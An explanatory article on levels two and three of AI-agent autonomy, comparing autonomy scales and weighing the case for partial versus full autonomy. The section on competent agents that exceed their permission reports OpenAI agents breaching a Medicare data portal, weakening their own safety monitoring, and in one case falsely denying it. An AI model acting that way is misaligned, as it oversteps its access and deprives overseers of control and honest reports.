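# Level-two and level-three autonomy in AI agents: supervised partial autonomy as an alternative to full autonomy

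## What levels two and three mean

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools, such as code execution, web browsing or messaging, to reach a goal. Developers can build an agent to finish a task alone, to share the task with a person, or to lead the work and consult a person along the way. They can choose either of the last two even when the model could manage without help. Researchers often number these arrangements. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a five-level scale, which several later frameworks have adopted. The user directs everything at level one, is a collaborator at level two and a consultant at level three, and can only watch at level five. Levels two and three are forms of partial autonomy, which some researchers consider a better goal for the field than removing the person.

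### Autonomy, capability and agency

Nobody has settled what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two leading companies that stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Taken literally, OpenAI's definition leaves hardly any room for level two, where the user does part of the task. Anthropic's definition requires the model to direct the process but doesn't specify how much the user does. Feng and colleagues use a broader definition: a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and acts in an environment. This includes an assistant that waits for every instruction, so their scale can start with almost no independence.

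By autonomy they mean the extent to which developers designed the agent to operate without its user's involvement. The definition turns on design. Capability is a separate matter: how well the agent performs, usually on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. A developer can take a very capable agent and require it to consult the user before each action, and its autonomy is then low. A much weaker agent can run alone on a narrow, simple task. (The user need not be human. A chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user.)

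In the same framework, agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and in practice it depends largely on the agent's tools. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised. It has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

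Other work also separates capability from autonomy. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, had already argued that growing capability makes new ways for people and AI to work together possible but doesn't determine which one designers choose. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large enterprise, turns the idea into a review procedure. Reviewers rate what an agent can do and use that rating as one factor in deciding which level of autonomy to allow.

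In practice the concepts depend on each other more than their definitions suggest. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, point out that a person has fewer chances to correct errors as autonomy rises, so a highly autonomous agent works reliably only if its tools stay within what the model can handle by itself. Capability also affects measurements of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts its tasks with no help. The evaluator then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes a threshold, and assigns a level based on how much involvement it needed. But an agent can fail the first round because it is weak, or because its developers built it to stop and wait for an answer. The evaluator cannot distinguish these cases by whether the agent passed. Only the record of what the user did could distinguish them, and it may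 show the same help in both.

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues isolate autonomy by holding everything else fixed. Their example agent runs on a model that can operate a graphical interface. It has tools for navigating that interface, browsing the web, running code and writing documents, and it shares a computer with its user. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

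At level one, the user is the operator, who breaks the request into smaller jobs and decides their order. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user presses a shortcut, and offers completions when the user moves to a code editor to plot data. It acts only when the user invokes it or approves a suggestion. The user makes judgements of preference, such as which data source deserves more trust.

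At **level two**, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user can change, delete or add steps directly. They then divide the work. In the example, the user asks the agent to read and summarise reports but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. Both work in parallel and put their findings into a shared document, where the user can rewrite anything the agent has contributed. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports it, and the user decides to skip the article. Later the user asks the agent for help with an outline. Either side can start an exchange, and Feng and colleagues expect communication to be richer and more frequent at this level than at any other.

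The user can also stop the agent and finish its part of the work, for example if it repeats the same search endlessly or cites papers that do not exist. This transfer of control from the agent to the person in the middle of a task is called a takeover. Feng and colleagues list two controls as indispensable at level two: a way to transfer control in both directions and a shared representation of progress. The second supports the first, since a person who cannot see where the work stands will struggle to pick it up. A level-two agent, unlike a level-one agent, may be busy when the user wants it because it has long-running jobs of its own.

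At **level three**, the user acts as a consultant. As at level two, the agent drafts a plan and shows it to the user, but the user no longer edits it by hand. Instead, the user says what should change and the agent regenerates the plan. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any quantitative analysis, so the agent drops its last step. From there the agent does most of the work and starts most of the exchanges. It asks the user which areas of the literature deserve a closer look and whether its references are reliable. The agent pauses for each of these consultations, and the user's answer can change what it does next. The user can also take the initiative by commenting on the draft, pausing the agent at a given step or having earlier work redone, but may have no way to take over the work.

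Level three needs a control that draws out detailed feedback from the user, since "approve" and "reject" buttons cannot convey expertise or preferences. A level-two user has to learn what the agent does well before delegating sensibly, whereas at level three the agent has to do more of the learning, because it needs to know something about what its particular user can contribute and when.

The boundary between these two levels is not sharp. Feng and colleagues write that a level-three agent "may" offer the user no way to take over, so that lack cannot define the level. They place GitHub's coding agent, as it stood in June 2025, at level three. It leads the work, as at level three, but a programmer can generally edit such an agent's files directly, as at level two. When the criteria conflict, who leads the planning is probably the better guide, because it determines how much of the task the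 person understands when something goes wrong.

At level four, where the user is the approver, the agent shows its plan for information only. Before it starts, the user can name actions that require approval, such as anything behind a login screen. The agent chooses the datasets, skips articles it cannot open and interrupts the user mainly for things it cannot supply itself, such as a password or a key for an analysis tool. If the user has no key, it changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it asks the user to accept or reject its decision to produce a casual document in bullet points, whereas a level-three agent might ask at that point what the user wants from the report.

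At level five, the user is an observer. The agent turns a request into a finished report with code and figures without asking the user anything, and it works around obstacles. The user can read an activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

### The same numbers on other scales

"Level three" may mean something different in other documents. The best-known scale of this kind comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels zero to five, and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, restates them for drivers. Morris and colleagues also count from zero to five but name each level after the AI's role. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of the program the model controls. Its levels are unnumbered,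 so the table counts them from zero.

| Number | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | SAE International: driving | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | Driver does all the driving | No AI | Simple processor: nothing in the program's flow |
| 1 | Operator: plans and directs, with help on demand | System steers or controls speed; driver does the rest | Tool: automates small sub-tasks | Router: which of two prepared paths to follow |
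| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works with the agent, can take over | System steers and controls speed; driver supervises throughout | Consultant: substantive role, but only when a person invokes it | Tool call: which tool to run, with what inputs |
| 3 | Consultant: gives knowledge and direction while the agent leads | System drives; person must take over on request | Collaborator: coordinates goals and tasks with a person as an equal | Multi-step agent: what to do next and whether to continue |
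| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | System drives under limited conditions; no one need take over | Expert: drives the interaction while a person guides or does sub-tasks | Fully autonomous agent: creates and runs new code |
| 5 | Observer: watches, can switch the agent off | System drives wherever a competent driver could | Agent: fully autonomous | (none) |

Morris and colleagues call level two "consultant" and level three "collaborator". Feng and colleagues reverse the labels, because in their framework the consultant is the person, whereas in Morris's it is the AI. Judging by the descriptions, the scales look roughly one step apart. An AI that works only when someone invokes it is level two for Morris and level one for Feng. Equal collaboration is level three for Morris and level two for Feng, and an AI that leads while a person gives guidance and feedback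 is level four for Morris and level three for Feng.

The driving scale also misleads in a less obvious way, because the person's role at each driving level differs from the user's role at the same agent level. At driving level two the driver supervises constantly, whereas the user of a level-two agent does a share of the work and looks at the agent's part from time to time. At driving level three, by definition, the car handles the whole driving task and the person need not watch, but must take over when the car issues a request to intervene. A level-three agent may offer no way to take over, and it requests knowledge or direction instead. The road record of driving levels two and three is therefore relevant to any agent whose design relies on constant monitoring or sudden takeovers, whatever level its developer assigns it.

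Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by their program code, with little regard to the user. On the bottom rung of their scale, the program merely prints the model's output, and near the top, the model controls when a loop stops. The example agent in Feng and colleagues' paper keeps the same model and tools throughout, so it could move from level two to level five without changing rung. Because it can execute code, it might be on the top rung even while a person edits its plan and works beside it, if nothing constrains the code it writes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. For Feng and colleagues, a fully autonomous system is one whose user has no say.

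Other scales also use the same level numbers for different degrees of autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to agents. Its "intermediate autonomy" covers a system that performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. Lassiter and Bent list this as level three. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) equates it with Feng's level two, although the description fits Feng's level three, in which the agent leads and consults the user, at least as well. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, uses a five-level rubric in which level three requires human approval for consequential decisions, which is close to Feng's level four.

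Mirsky's scale (2025) grades an agent's ability, whereas Feng's grades its design. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Mirsky reserves level three for an agent that recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. The agents in that study carried out sub-tasks such as sending email and running shell commands on their own, but they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners, so they rated level two. A developer can move an agent to Feng's level three by changing how it works with its user, but an agent must be able to recognise its own limits to reach Mirsky's.

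### Stages, steps and tools

Graded scales of automation are much older than AI agents. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) trace them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978 for operating undersea equipment remotely. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea by rating information gathering, analysis, decision and action separately, so that a system could rank high on one and low on another. Many newer scales have dropped this refinement.

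Suppose an office asks an agent to find a new supplier. The agent searches the web and compares prices without asking anyone, so it is close to fully autonomous in gathering and analysis. It shares the decision, because it proposes a supplier and a person chooses. It then drafts an enquiry, but a person has to send it. On Feng's scale, the agent works at something like level five while it searches and level four when it reaches the email. A second agent might check every search with its user but send messages on its own authority. An average over stages could give both agents the same number, even though a wasted search only loses the office a little time and a mistaken order may bind it to a contract.

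Safin and Balta handle the difference with a second axis. They keep the five levels of autonomy and add five levels of agency:

1. The agent reasons only over material that someone supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form.
3. It can read outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It can make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
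5. It can commit changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

The supplier agent searches at agency level three and drafts messages at level four, and sending them would be level five. Safin and Balta insist that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it, so a manager's approval does not make a sent message any easier to recall.

On their map, an agent with read-only access can run at high autonomy even under strict rules. Their example scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. An agent that updates official records or sends formal notices should run at low autonomy, with an official triggering each step. The supplier agent resembles the read-only agent until it has a draft, and then resembles the agent that sends notices. Read-only access still carries some risk, because a web search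 sends the query to someone else's server, and the query may contain confidential information.

Safin and Balta also let autonomy vary within a single task. A checkpoint, meaning a fixed pause at which a person must approve, reject or correct the work, moves the agent towards level four at that step without changing the other steps. Surveys of real systems also show that autonomy varies within a workflow. For *ZGCM-1*, nine core contributors each rated the autonomy of AI in 11 kinds of research and development work. Their ratings ranged from level two to level four, and the report concludes that a rating for each task describes the work better than one for the whole workflow. The contributors were rating their own process, and the rubric was too coarse for small differences to matter, but a spread of three levels within one team's work is large enough to take seriously.

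Commercial products also span several levels. Staufer and colleagues applied Feng's levels to 30 widely used agents, relying on public documentation and demonstrations without testing the agents' behaviour. They rated OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at levels two to four. They rated HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, at one to three while a customer designs the agent and at five once the agent runs on automatic triggers. They rated "deep research" modes, in which an assistant searches at length and then writes a report, at three to five. Feng and two colleagues had put Google's version at three in 2025. A product's name therefore does not identify its level, so a developer or buyer has to ask about a particular mode with particular settings.

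The car industry faced this problem much earlier. SAE International acknowledges that the automation's role and the conditions in which it performs that role are independent, and that its taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. For levels one to four, it therefore requires an accurate description to state both the level and the operational design domain, meaning the conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for, such as slow motorway traffic. One car can have several features, and SAE International assigns the level to whichever is engaged at the time. The equivalent for an agent would be to state a level for each kind of step, along with the tools the agent can use in that step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and profile agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the agent's power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality.

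A single autonomy level for an agent is useful because it is easy to communicate and because schemes such as autonomy certificates, which would cap the level at which an agent may run, need one. For a cap, though, the highest level the agent reaches at any consequential step is more informative than its typical level.

### In the loop and on the loop

The older phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position relative to a single action. In the rubric of Liu and colleagues, a person in the loop is necessary for every action, so the agent waits for them. With a person on the loop, the agent acts and the person can intervene. The rubric's highest-risk category has no real-time oversight.

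Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" corresponds to a single level. At level two, the user is in the loop while agreeing on a plan with the agent, and on the loop while the agent summarises reports in parallel. At level three, the user is in the loop during consultations and on the loop between them, at least if the design lets the user pause the agent. At level four, the user is in the loop for actions that need approval. Definitions of level five differ. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an off-switch, while Safin and Balta, who adapted the scale for public administration, have a supervisor who reviews flagged exceptions and can intervene, which is on the loop in the ordinary sense.

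Both phrases, like the levels, describe the role a designer intended. For cars, SAE International states explicitly that a driver who neglects to watch the road while the automation is engaged still has the role of driver. Similarly, a person with a working pause button is still on the loop even if they are looking elsewhere when the agent makes a mistake.

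## The case for and against partial autonomy as a research goal

Autonomy is a design choice, so a developer whose agent could finish a job alone needs a reason to keep a person involved. Researchers have offered many reasons, which support three different claims. Some hold that nobody should ever build a fully autonomous agent, which makes partial autonomy a permanent limit. Others see partial autonomy as a stage in which people stay closely involved for now and step back as agents improve. A more modest claim is that joint work between people and agents deserves more research than it gets, whatever companies deploy. Writers often mix up these claims, although the same evidence can affect each one differently. For example, rapid progress in agents shortens the stage, but it doesn't refute the case for a permanent limit and has little bearing on whether researchers neglect joint work.

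### A permanent limit

Mitchell and colleagues base their case against fully autonomous agents on product marketing, industry surveys, news and earlier research. They list 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and consider what happens to each as a model controls more of a program. Some risks, such as invented facts, exist at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying language model. They conclude that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up more control. For efficiency and a few other values, more autonomy brings benefits as well as risks.

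Their most concrete argument is about security. If developers control the code an agent can use, they can rule out particular dangers, for example by blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open a connection that its developers didn't foresee, even if it is good at its job. Better models don't remove the problem, because an attacker who hijacks a capable agent can do more with it than with a weak one.

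Their definition of full autonomy, as code that an agent writes and runs "beyond predefined constraints", is harder to use. The paper's table of levels omits those three words, so a programmer's assistant reaches the top level as soon as it runs a script it has written, even if the programmer reads every change. With those words included, the definition excludes an agent that works all night with nobody watching, as long as it stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what its code can reach.

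Neither version depends on what the user does. The version with constraints is easier to defend and is probably what Mitchell and colleagues mean, since they also recommend new methods for verifying that agents stay within set limits. But it supports sandboxes and restricted access, which an agent can have at any level of autonomy. It gives no reason to prefer a user who collaborates or advises over one who only approves risky steps, because their term "semi-autonomous" covers every level below full autonomy.

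The paper also doesn't measure how often harm occurs at any level, so its claim that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgement. It finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although its discussion of efficiency allows that accurate systems could help people more as autonomy rises. It closes with a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The episode is good evidence for a human check before an irreversible act, but that kind of check is closer to level-four approval than to collaboration.

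Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, are more explicit about permanence. They consider the idea that the ban might expire one day and reject it, on the ground that some of their 12 arguments have no time limit. One is that a system able to replace the goal people gave it could adopt a goal that threatens humanity. Their target is narrower than the title suggests, however. A fully autonomous AI, for them, develops its own objectives and does so without responsible human oversight. An agent that turns a request into a finished report without asking a single question wouldn't qualify, because its user set the objective. (They are stricter about weapons, where they think a system that merely adapts to its surroundings is dangerous enough if nobody oversees it.)

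So two papers with nearly the same title would forbid different things, and both would permit some agents that Feng and colleagues place at level five. Anyone who cites them in favour of levels two and three needs a further argument. The most likely one starts from Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion that people need to be able to say "no" when a system departs from what they value. Refusing sensibly requires some understanding of what the agent is doing, and a user who shares the work is more likely to have it than one who sees only a finished result.

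### A stage that ends

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should prioritize human-agent systems over autonomous ones "at this developmental stage". They give three reasons. Language models produce plausible falsehoods, which a person can correct as the work proceeds. Requests are often ambiguous, and an agent that can ask for clarification needn't act on a wrong assumption. When something goes wrong, it is easier to establish who is responsible if a person took part in the decision.

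Better agents will weaken some of these arguments more than others. The reliability argument is the most vulnerable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. The ambiguity argument should last longer, because even a highly skilled agent cannot know which of two acceptable data sources its user prefers unless that preference is recorded somewhere. The accountability argument doesn't depend on the agent's skill, but it gives the weakest reason of the three to expect better outcomes, because a company can name a supervisor as responsible for an error that the supervisor had no real chance of noticing.

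Zou and colleagues put the trade-off in a formula. The utility of a system is

U = V · S − C_h − C_e

where V is the value of a successful task, S the success rate, C_h the cost of human involvement and C_e the cost of errors. The best amount of involvement, h*, is whatever amount makes U largest. More involvement should raise S and lower C_e, but it also raises C_h.

In a simple case, every failure costs the same amount, F, so C_e is (1 − S) · F. Involving a person is then worthwhile if the drop in the failure rate, multiplied by V + F, is greater than the cost of the person's time. For example, suppose a task is worth £100 and a consultation costs £15. A weak agent succeeds 80% of the time alone and 95% with the consultation. A later, better agent succeeds 95% of the time alone and 98% with it. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

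| Agent and cost of a failure | Utility alone | Utility with consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, £50 per failure | £70 | £77.50 |
| Better agent, £50 per failure | £92.50 | £82 |
| Better agent, £1,000 per failure | £45 | £63 |

As the agent improves, the consultation stops being worth its cost. It becomes worthwhile again if a failure costs more than £400, which could easily happen because people tend to give better agents more access and more important work. Zou and colleagues themselves expect h* to decline gradually as AI advances, and they repeat this concession in three of their replies to critics. For a given task, h* declines if the failure rate falls faster than the cost of a failure grows.

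Zou and colleagues report substantial objections from critics. Autonomous agents promise lower labour costs, easy scaling and operation around the clock, while people are slow to respond and expensive to train and employ. Human feedback can also be inconsistent, biased or wrong, so an agent might learn more from structured data or from practising against itself. Zou and colleagues answer that even imperfect feedback carries context that models lack, and that a short delay is acceptable on complex work if it raises the success rate. They also suggest that agents do many sub-tasks alone and involve people only at critical decision points. This answers the complaint about delay but concedes considerable autonomy, because an agent designed like that is at least at level three, and at level four if the critical points are mainly approvals.

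Developers cannot yet use the formula to find h*, because nobody routinely measures C_h. Zou and colleagues complain that current evaluations focus on the agent's accuracy and often ignore the burden on the person. The formula also assumes that human involvement raises the success rate, which experiments can test by comparing human-agent teams with agents working alone.

### What changed Karpathy's advice

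Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later led AI at Tesla, is probably the best-known advocate of partial autonomy in products. Nine months after arguing for it, he was advising people to take themselves out of the loop, though his own words show less of a reversal than this suggests.

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy told a start-up school audience to build "partial autonomy products" instead of flashy demonstrations of autonomous agents. His main example was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model. Its user can accept a suggested completion, have the model change a selected passage or a whole file, or let it work across the entire project. Karpathy called this range an autonomy slider. In his own work, he kept the AI "on the leash" by asking for small changes that he could verify quickly. A model could produce a thousand lines of code instantly, but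 he still had to check them for bugs and security holes, which made him the bottleneck.

Karpathy's reason, as Wang (2025) summarises it in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, is the gap between a demonstration, which has to work once, and a product, which has to work every time. He had seen that gap in self-driving cars. He limited his recommendation to the present with the words "at this stage", and he told developers to think about how to make their products more autonomous over time.

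By March 2026 his way of working had changed. In the No Priors podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he said that something "flipped" in December 2025, when he went from writing most of his code to delegating nearly all of it. He didn't think he had typed a line since. He said that to get the most from the new tools, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck".

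Karpathy's example was autoresearch, a system he had built to improve the training of a small language model. The agent gets an objective, a metric and some boundaries, then runs one experiment after another. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent found settings overnight that Karpathy, with two decades of experience, had missed when he tuned the same code by hand. Critics replied that automated tuning was years old. Karpathy answered that earlier systems couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from previous experiments as a language model can. The test used only 630 lines of training code, and the training code at leading laboratories is vastly larger.

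In both years Karpathy considered human checking the slow part of the work. In 2025 he kept the agent's output small enough for a person to check, and in 2026 he replaced that check with a metric a computer could calculate. This works only where such a metric exists, as he acknowledged: "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it". He added that agents still sometimes produced nonsense, and that models had trouble understanding what he intended and knowing when to ask clarifying questions. He had also kept the agent that runs his home out of his email and calendar, partly for security and privacy.

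The agents' ability and the kind of task he was discussing had therefore both changed. In both years he thought people should hand over more as agents become more dependable, and he treated partial autonomy as a stage from the beginning. But the March interview also covers tasks without a clean metric. For ordinary programming, he described running several agents at once and reviewing their work as well as he could, "depending on how much you care about that code", which is a much looser standard than checking every small change.

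### Improving AI together

Three months before autoresearch appeared, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, warned against almost exactly that approach in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They argue for "co-improvement", which means training AI specifically to do AI research with people, at every step from choosing problems to analysing errors, instead of aiming for AI that improves itself with no human involvement. They claim that co-improvement would be both faster and safer.

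The argument for speed starts from the different strengths that people and models currently have. Past breakthroughs, such as pairing a large set of labelled images with a new network design, took researchers years and many dead ends, so anything that makes researchers better at research should bring the next one sooner. Weston and Foerster also point out that models' skills improve when developers target them. Models became good at coding because laboratories worked hard on it, whereas research collaboration has improved mostly as a by-product. They propose benchmarks for research collaboration and training data to improve models' scores.

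They argue that research is safer when people steer it, because people who take part in each round can notice that it is heading somewhere harmful, while an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal to the end. They also hope AI systems will help directly with safety problems, for example by being better than people at the theory needed to prove an AI safe.

This is a position paper without experiments, and a year later one of its two claims has held up better than the other. The claim about speed rests on the premise that AI is "not mature enough yet" to improve itself fully. That was reasonable in December 2025, but by March it no longer held for tuning a small model. The claim about steering lasts longer, but it depends on people being able to follow the research. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that they will be able to. If each AI system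 designs a better successor, the process may become too fast for people, or the judgements too complex. People might keep approving steps they don't understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. He suggests that experienced judges may already be reluctant to contradict a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk.

Weston and Foerster treat shared research as a stage in the technology's development. If co-improvement succeeds, they expect the result to be "a superintelligence system with ability to self-improve", the same end point as on the autonomous route. They also envisage people remaining a necessary part of all kinds of decisions, but they don't explain what would keep people necessary once the system can improve itself.

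### The case for removing the person

The autoresearch run suggests how much human involvement can slow research down. It completed seven hundred experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes, day and night. A person who had to approve each one would be the slowest part of the system even without sleeping. Pausing for approval less often reduces the delay, but the person then knows less about what happened between pauses.

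Competition adds to the pressure. A company that keeps people in its research may lose to one that doesn't, in which case its caution protects nobody. Conitzer examines this argument with a two-player game about whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one and so on. A player who starts the process gains 1 and gets nothing from the other player's doing so. Each process causes expected damage r, which both players suffer equally. If the damage adds up, a player who starts gets 1 − r when the other abstains and 1 − 2r when the other starts too, while a player who abstains gets 0 or −r. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which two processes are no more dangerous than one. Working out the best choice for each value of r gives the following:

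| Expected damage r | Damage from two processes adds up | Two processes are no more dangerous than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, and both end up worse off than if neither had | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Both may start or both may abstain; either outcome is stable |

The usual picture of a race, in which each side does what is best for itself and both lose, appears in only one cell. When risk is high, the argument that competitors won't wait is either wrong or true only because everyone believes it. Conitzer compares the second case to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. Each lights candles because the other will do it anyway, although they could agree not to.

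The game is deliberately simple. It leaves out any advantage of being first, and it models a decision far more dangerous than whether an office agent should ask questions. For everyday products r is probably small, and the competitive argument is strongest there, because a firm that removes unnecessary consultations gains and nobody is much worse off. The game also assumes that keeping people involved slows the work. If Weston and Foerster were right that joint research is faster, a company could keep people involved and still win, so their claim about speed also matters to the argument about safety.

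The evidence on speed and reliability has moved quickly in favour of autonomy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and would grow tenfold in another year if that rate held. Arguments for partial autonomy that depend on agents failing at long tasks are therefore weakening quickly.

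OpenAI has published comparable figures from its own research staff. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which probably produces more output than one person can read closely.

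Both sets of figures also show where people are still needed. METR's 27-hour figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and it comes from tasks with checkable answers, though METR finds that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. At OpenAI, agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, even though researchers presumably chose tasks they thought an agent could handle. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If the reason for partial autonomy is the need for reliability, the stage will end at very different times for different tasks, perhaps within the same team.

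### Competent agents that exceed their permission

Completion rates don't measure what else an agent does while working on a task, and on that question OpenAI's own disclosures count against handing over control. By 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

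*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The nineteen cases are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents carried out in that time, and a company that discloses more incidents will look worse than one that discloses fewer. The cases do show that an agent can be skilled enough to get past an obstacle it has no permission to bypass. Improvement on METR's measure won't prevent this and might make the consequences worse.

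These incidents are a problem for partial autonomy too. A level-three agent decides when to consult its user, and an agent that reads a routine instruction as permission will not ask. A false denial also misleads any user who relies on the agent's account of its work. A level-two user who sees the work directly is better placed to notice a problem, but only if they are looking at the right moment. The incidents therefore make a better case for limits that the agent cannot change, such as restricted access and monitoring outside its reach, than for more conversation between agent and user. They also make Mitchell and colleagues' concern with predefined constraints look stronger than their definition of full autonomy.

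### A subject that deserves more research

The claim about research priorities doesn't depend on when agents will become reliable. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that AI, like any technology, can develop in several directions. They say too much research goes into trying to automate all human labour, and too little into making people more capable or into teams of people and models. They blame economic incentives and the culture of computer science. They still consider automation clearly good in some cases.

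Someone who expects full autonomy to win eventually can still support research on partial autonomy, because businesses have to work with the agents they have, and those agents leave much of the work to people. This period may be long even if the technology advances quickly. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If this is right, people will supervise agents and share work with them for years after the first agents that could work without human help appear.

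Many problems in supervised autonomy also remain neglected. Zou and colleagues note that there is no standard measure of a supervisor's workload, that evaluations often replace real users with simulated ones that behave too uniformly, and that most studies examine the agent but hardly examine the person. Another neglected problem is the loss of skill among people who supervise for a long time. Progress on any of these would help whether partial autonomy turns out to be permanent or temporary, and would also help at level four, where people have to understand what they approve.

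It is harder to tell whether this neglect is a mistake. Unger and Narayanan's complaint about the balance of research would be stronger with evidence that an extra year of work on collaboration achieves more than an extra year on reliability, but such comparisons are rare.

### Corrections as training data

Research on partial autonomy can also bring full autonomy closer. When a level-two user rewrites a step in the agent's plan, the system has a record of both versions and of which one the user preferred. Developers already train models on such comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and training makes the higher-ranked kind more likely. Answers to a level-three agent's questions are also useful for training, because an agent that can predict an answer doesn't need to ask. Takeovers may be the most informative, since they show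 where the agent failed and how a person finished the job.

Karpathy explained in the interview that laboratories can improve models on anything with a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests, but struggle to teach them what a user intended and when to ask. Logs of corrections could be especially valuable because they contain this information. Zou and colleagues recommend using it. Their guidelines for human-agent systems call for "teachable" agents that learn continually from the people they work with, which is one reason they can expect the need for human involvement to fall. Weston and Foerster's proposed training data for research collaboration would presumably reduce that need in research too.

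None of these papers estimates how large the effect is. It may be small compared with what laboratories gain from automatic checks, which cost little and can run continuously. Training on corrections also benefits safety, since an agent that has learned what its users object to is less likely to do it.

How much this matters depends on the goal. Corrections are how partial autonomy ends if it is regarded as a stage. They are a problem for a researcher who wants it to be a permanent limit, because a successful level-two product could produce the data that makes its users dispensable. That researcher would do better to work on the supervisor's side, for instance on displays that make an agent's work quicker to check or on measurements of how many errors people catch, since this contributes less to an agent that runs alone. According to Zou and colleagues, however, most current research has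 people evaluate and correct an agent's outputs, which is the kind of work most likely to end up as training data. A company that wants to keep partial autonomy can at least decide separately whether its supplier may train on its staff's corrections.

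## Choosing a level for a task

A company that keeps people involved still has to decide how closely they should be involved in each task, and the right level can differ even among the same employee's tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics that affect how to hand over a task, including its duration and the resources it needs. Four of them matter most for choosing a level: how much damage an error does, whether anyone can undo it, how easily a person can check the result, and how much of the goal is still unstated. A fifth consideration, which the paper's list omits, is whether the person needs to learn or maintain the skill.

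### What to look for in the task

The damage an error does depends heavily on whether it can be reversed. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for software security, Ghanem (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". But people can only undo errors they notice. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet that takes seconds to correct may go unnoticed for a year, so the damage also depends on how easy the work is to check.

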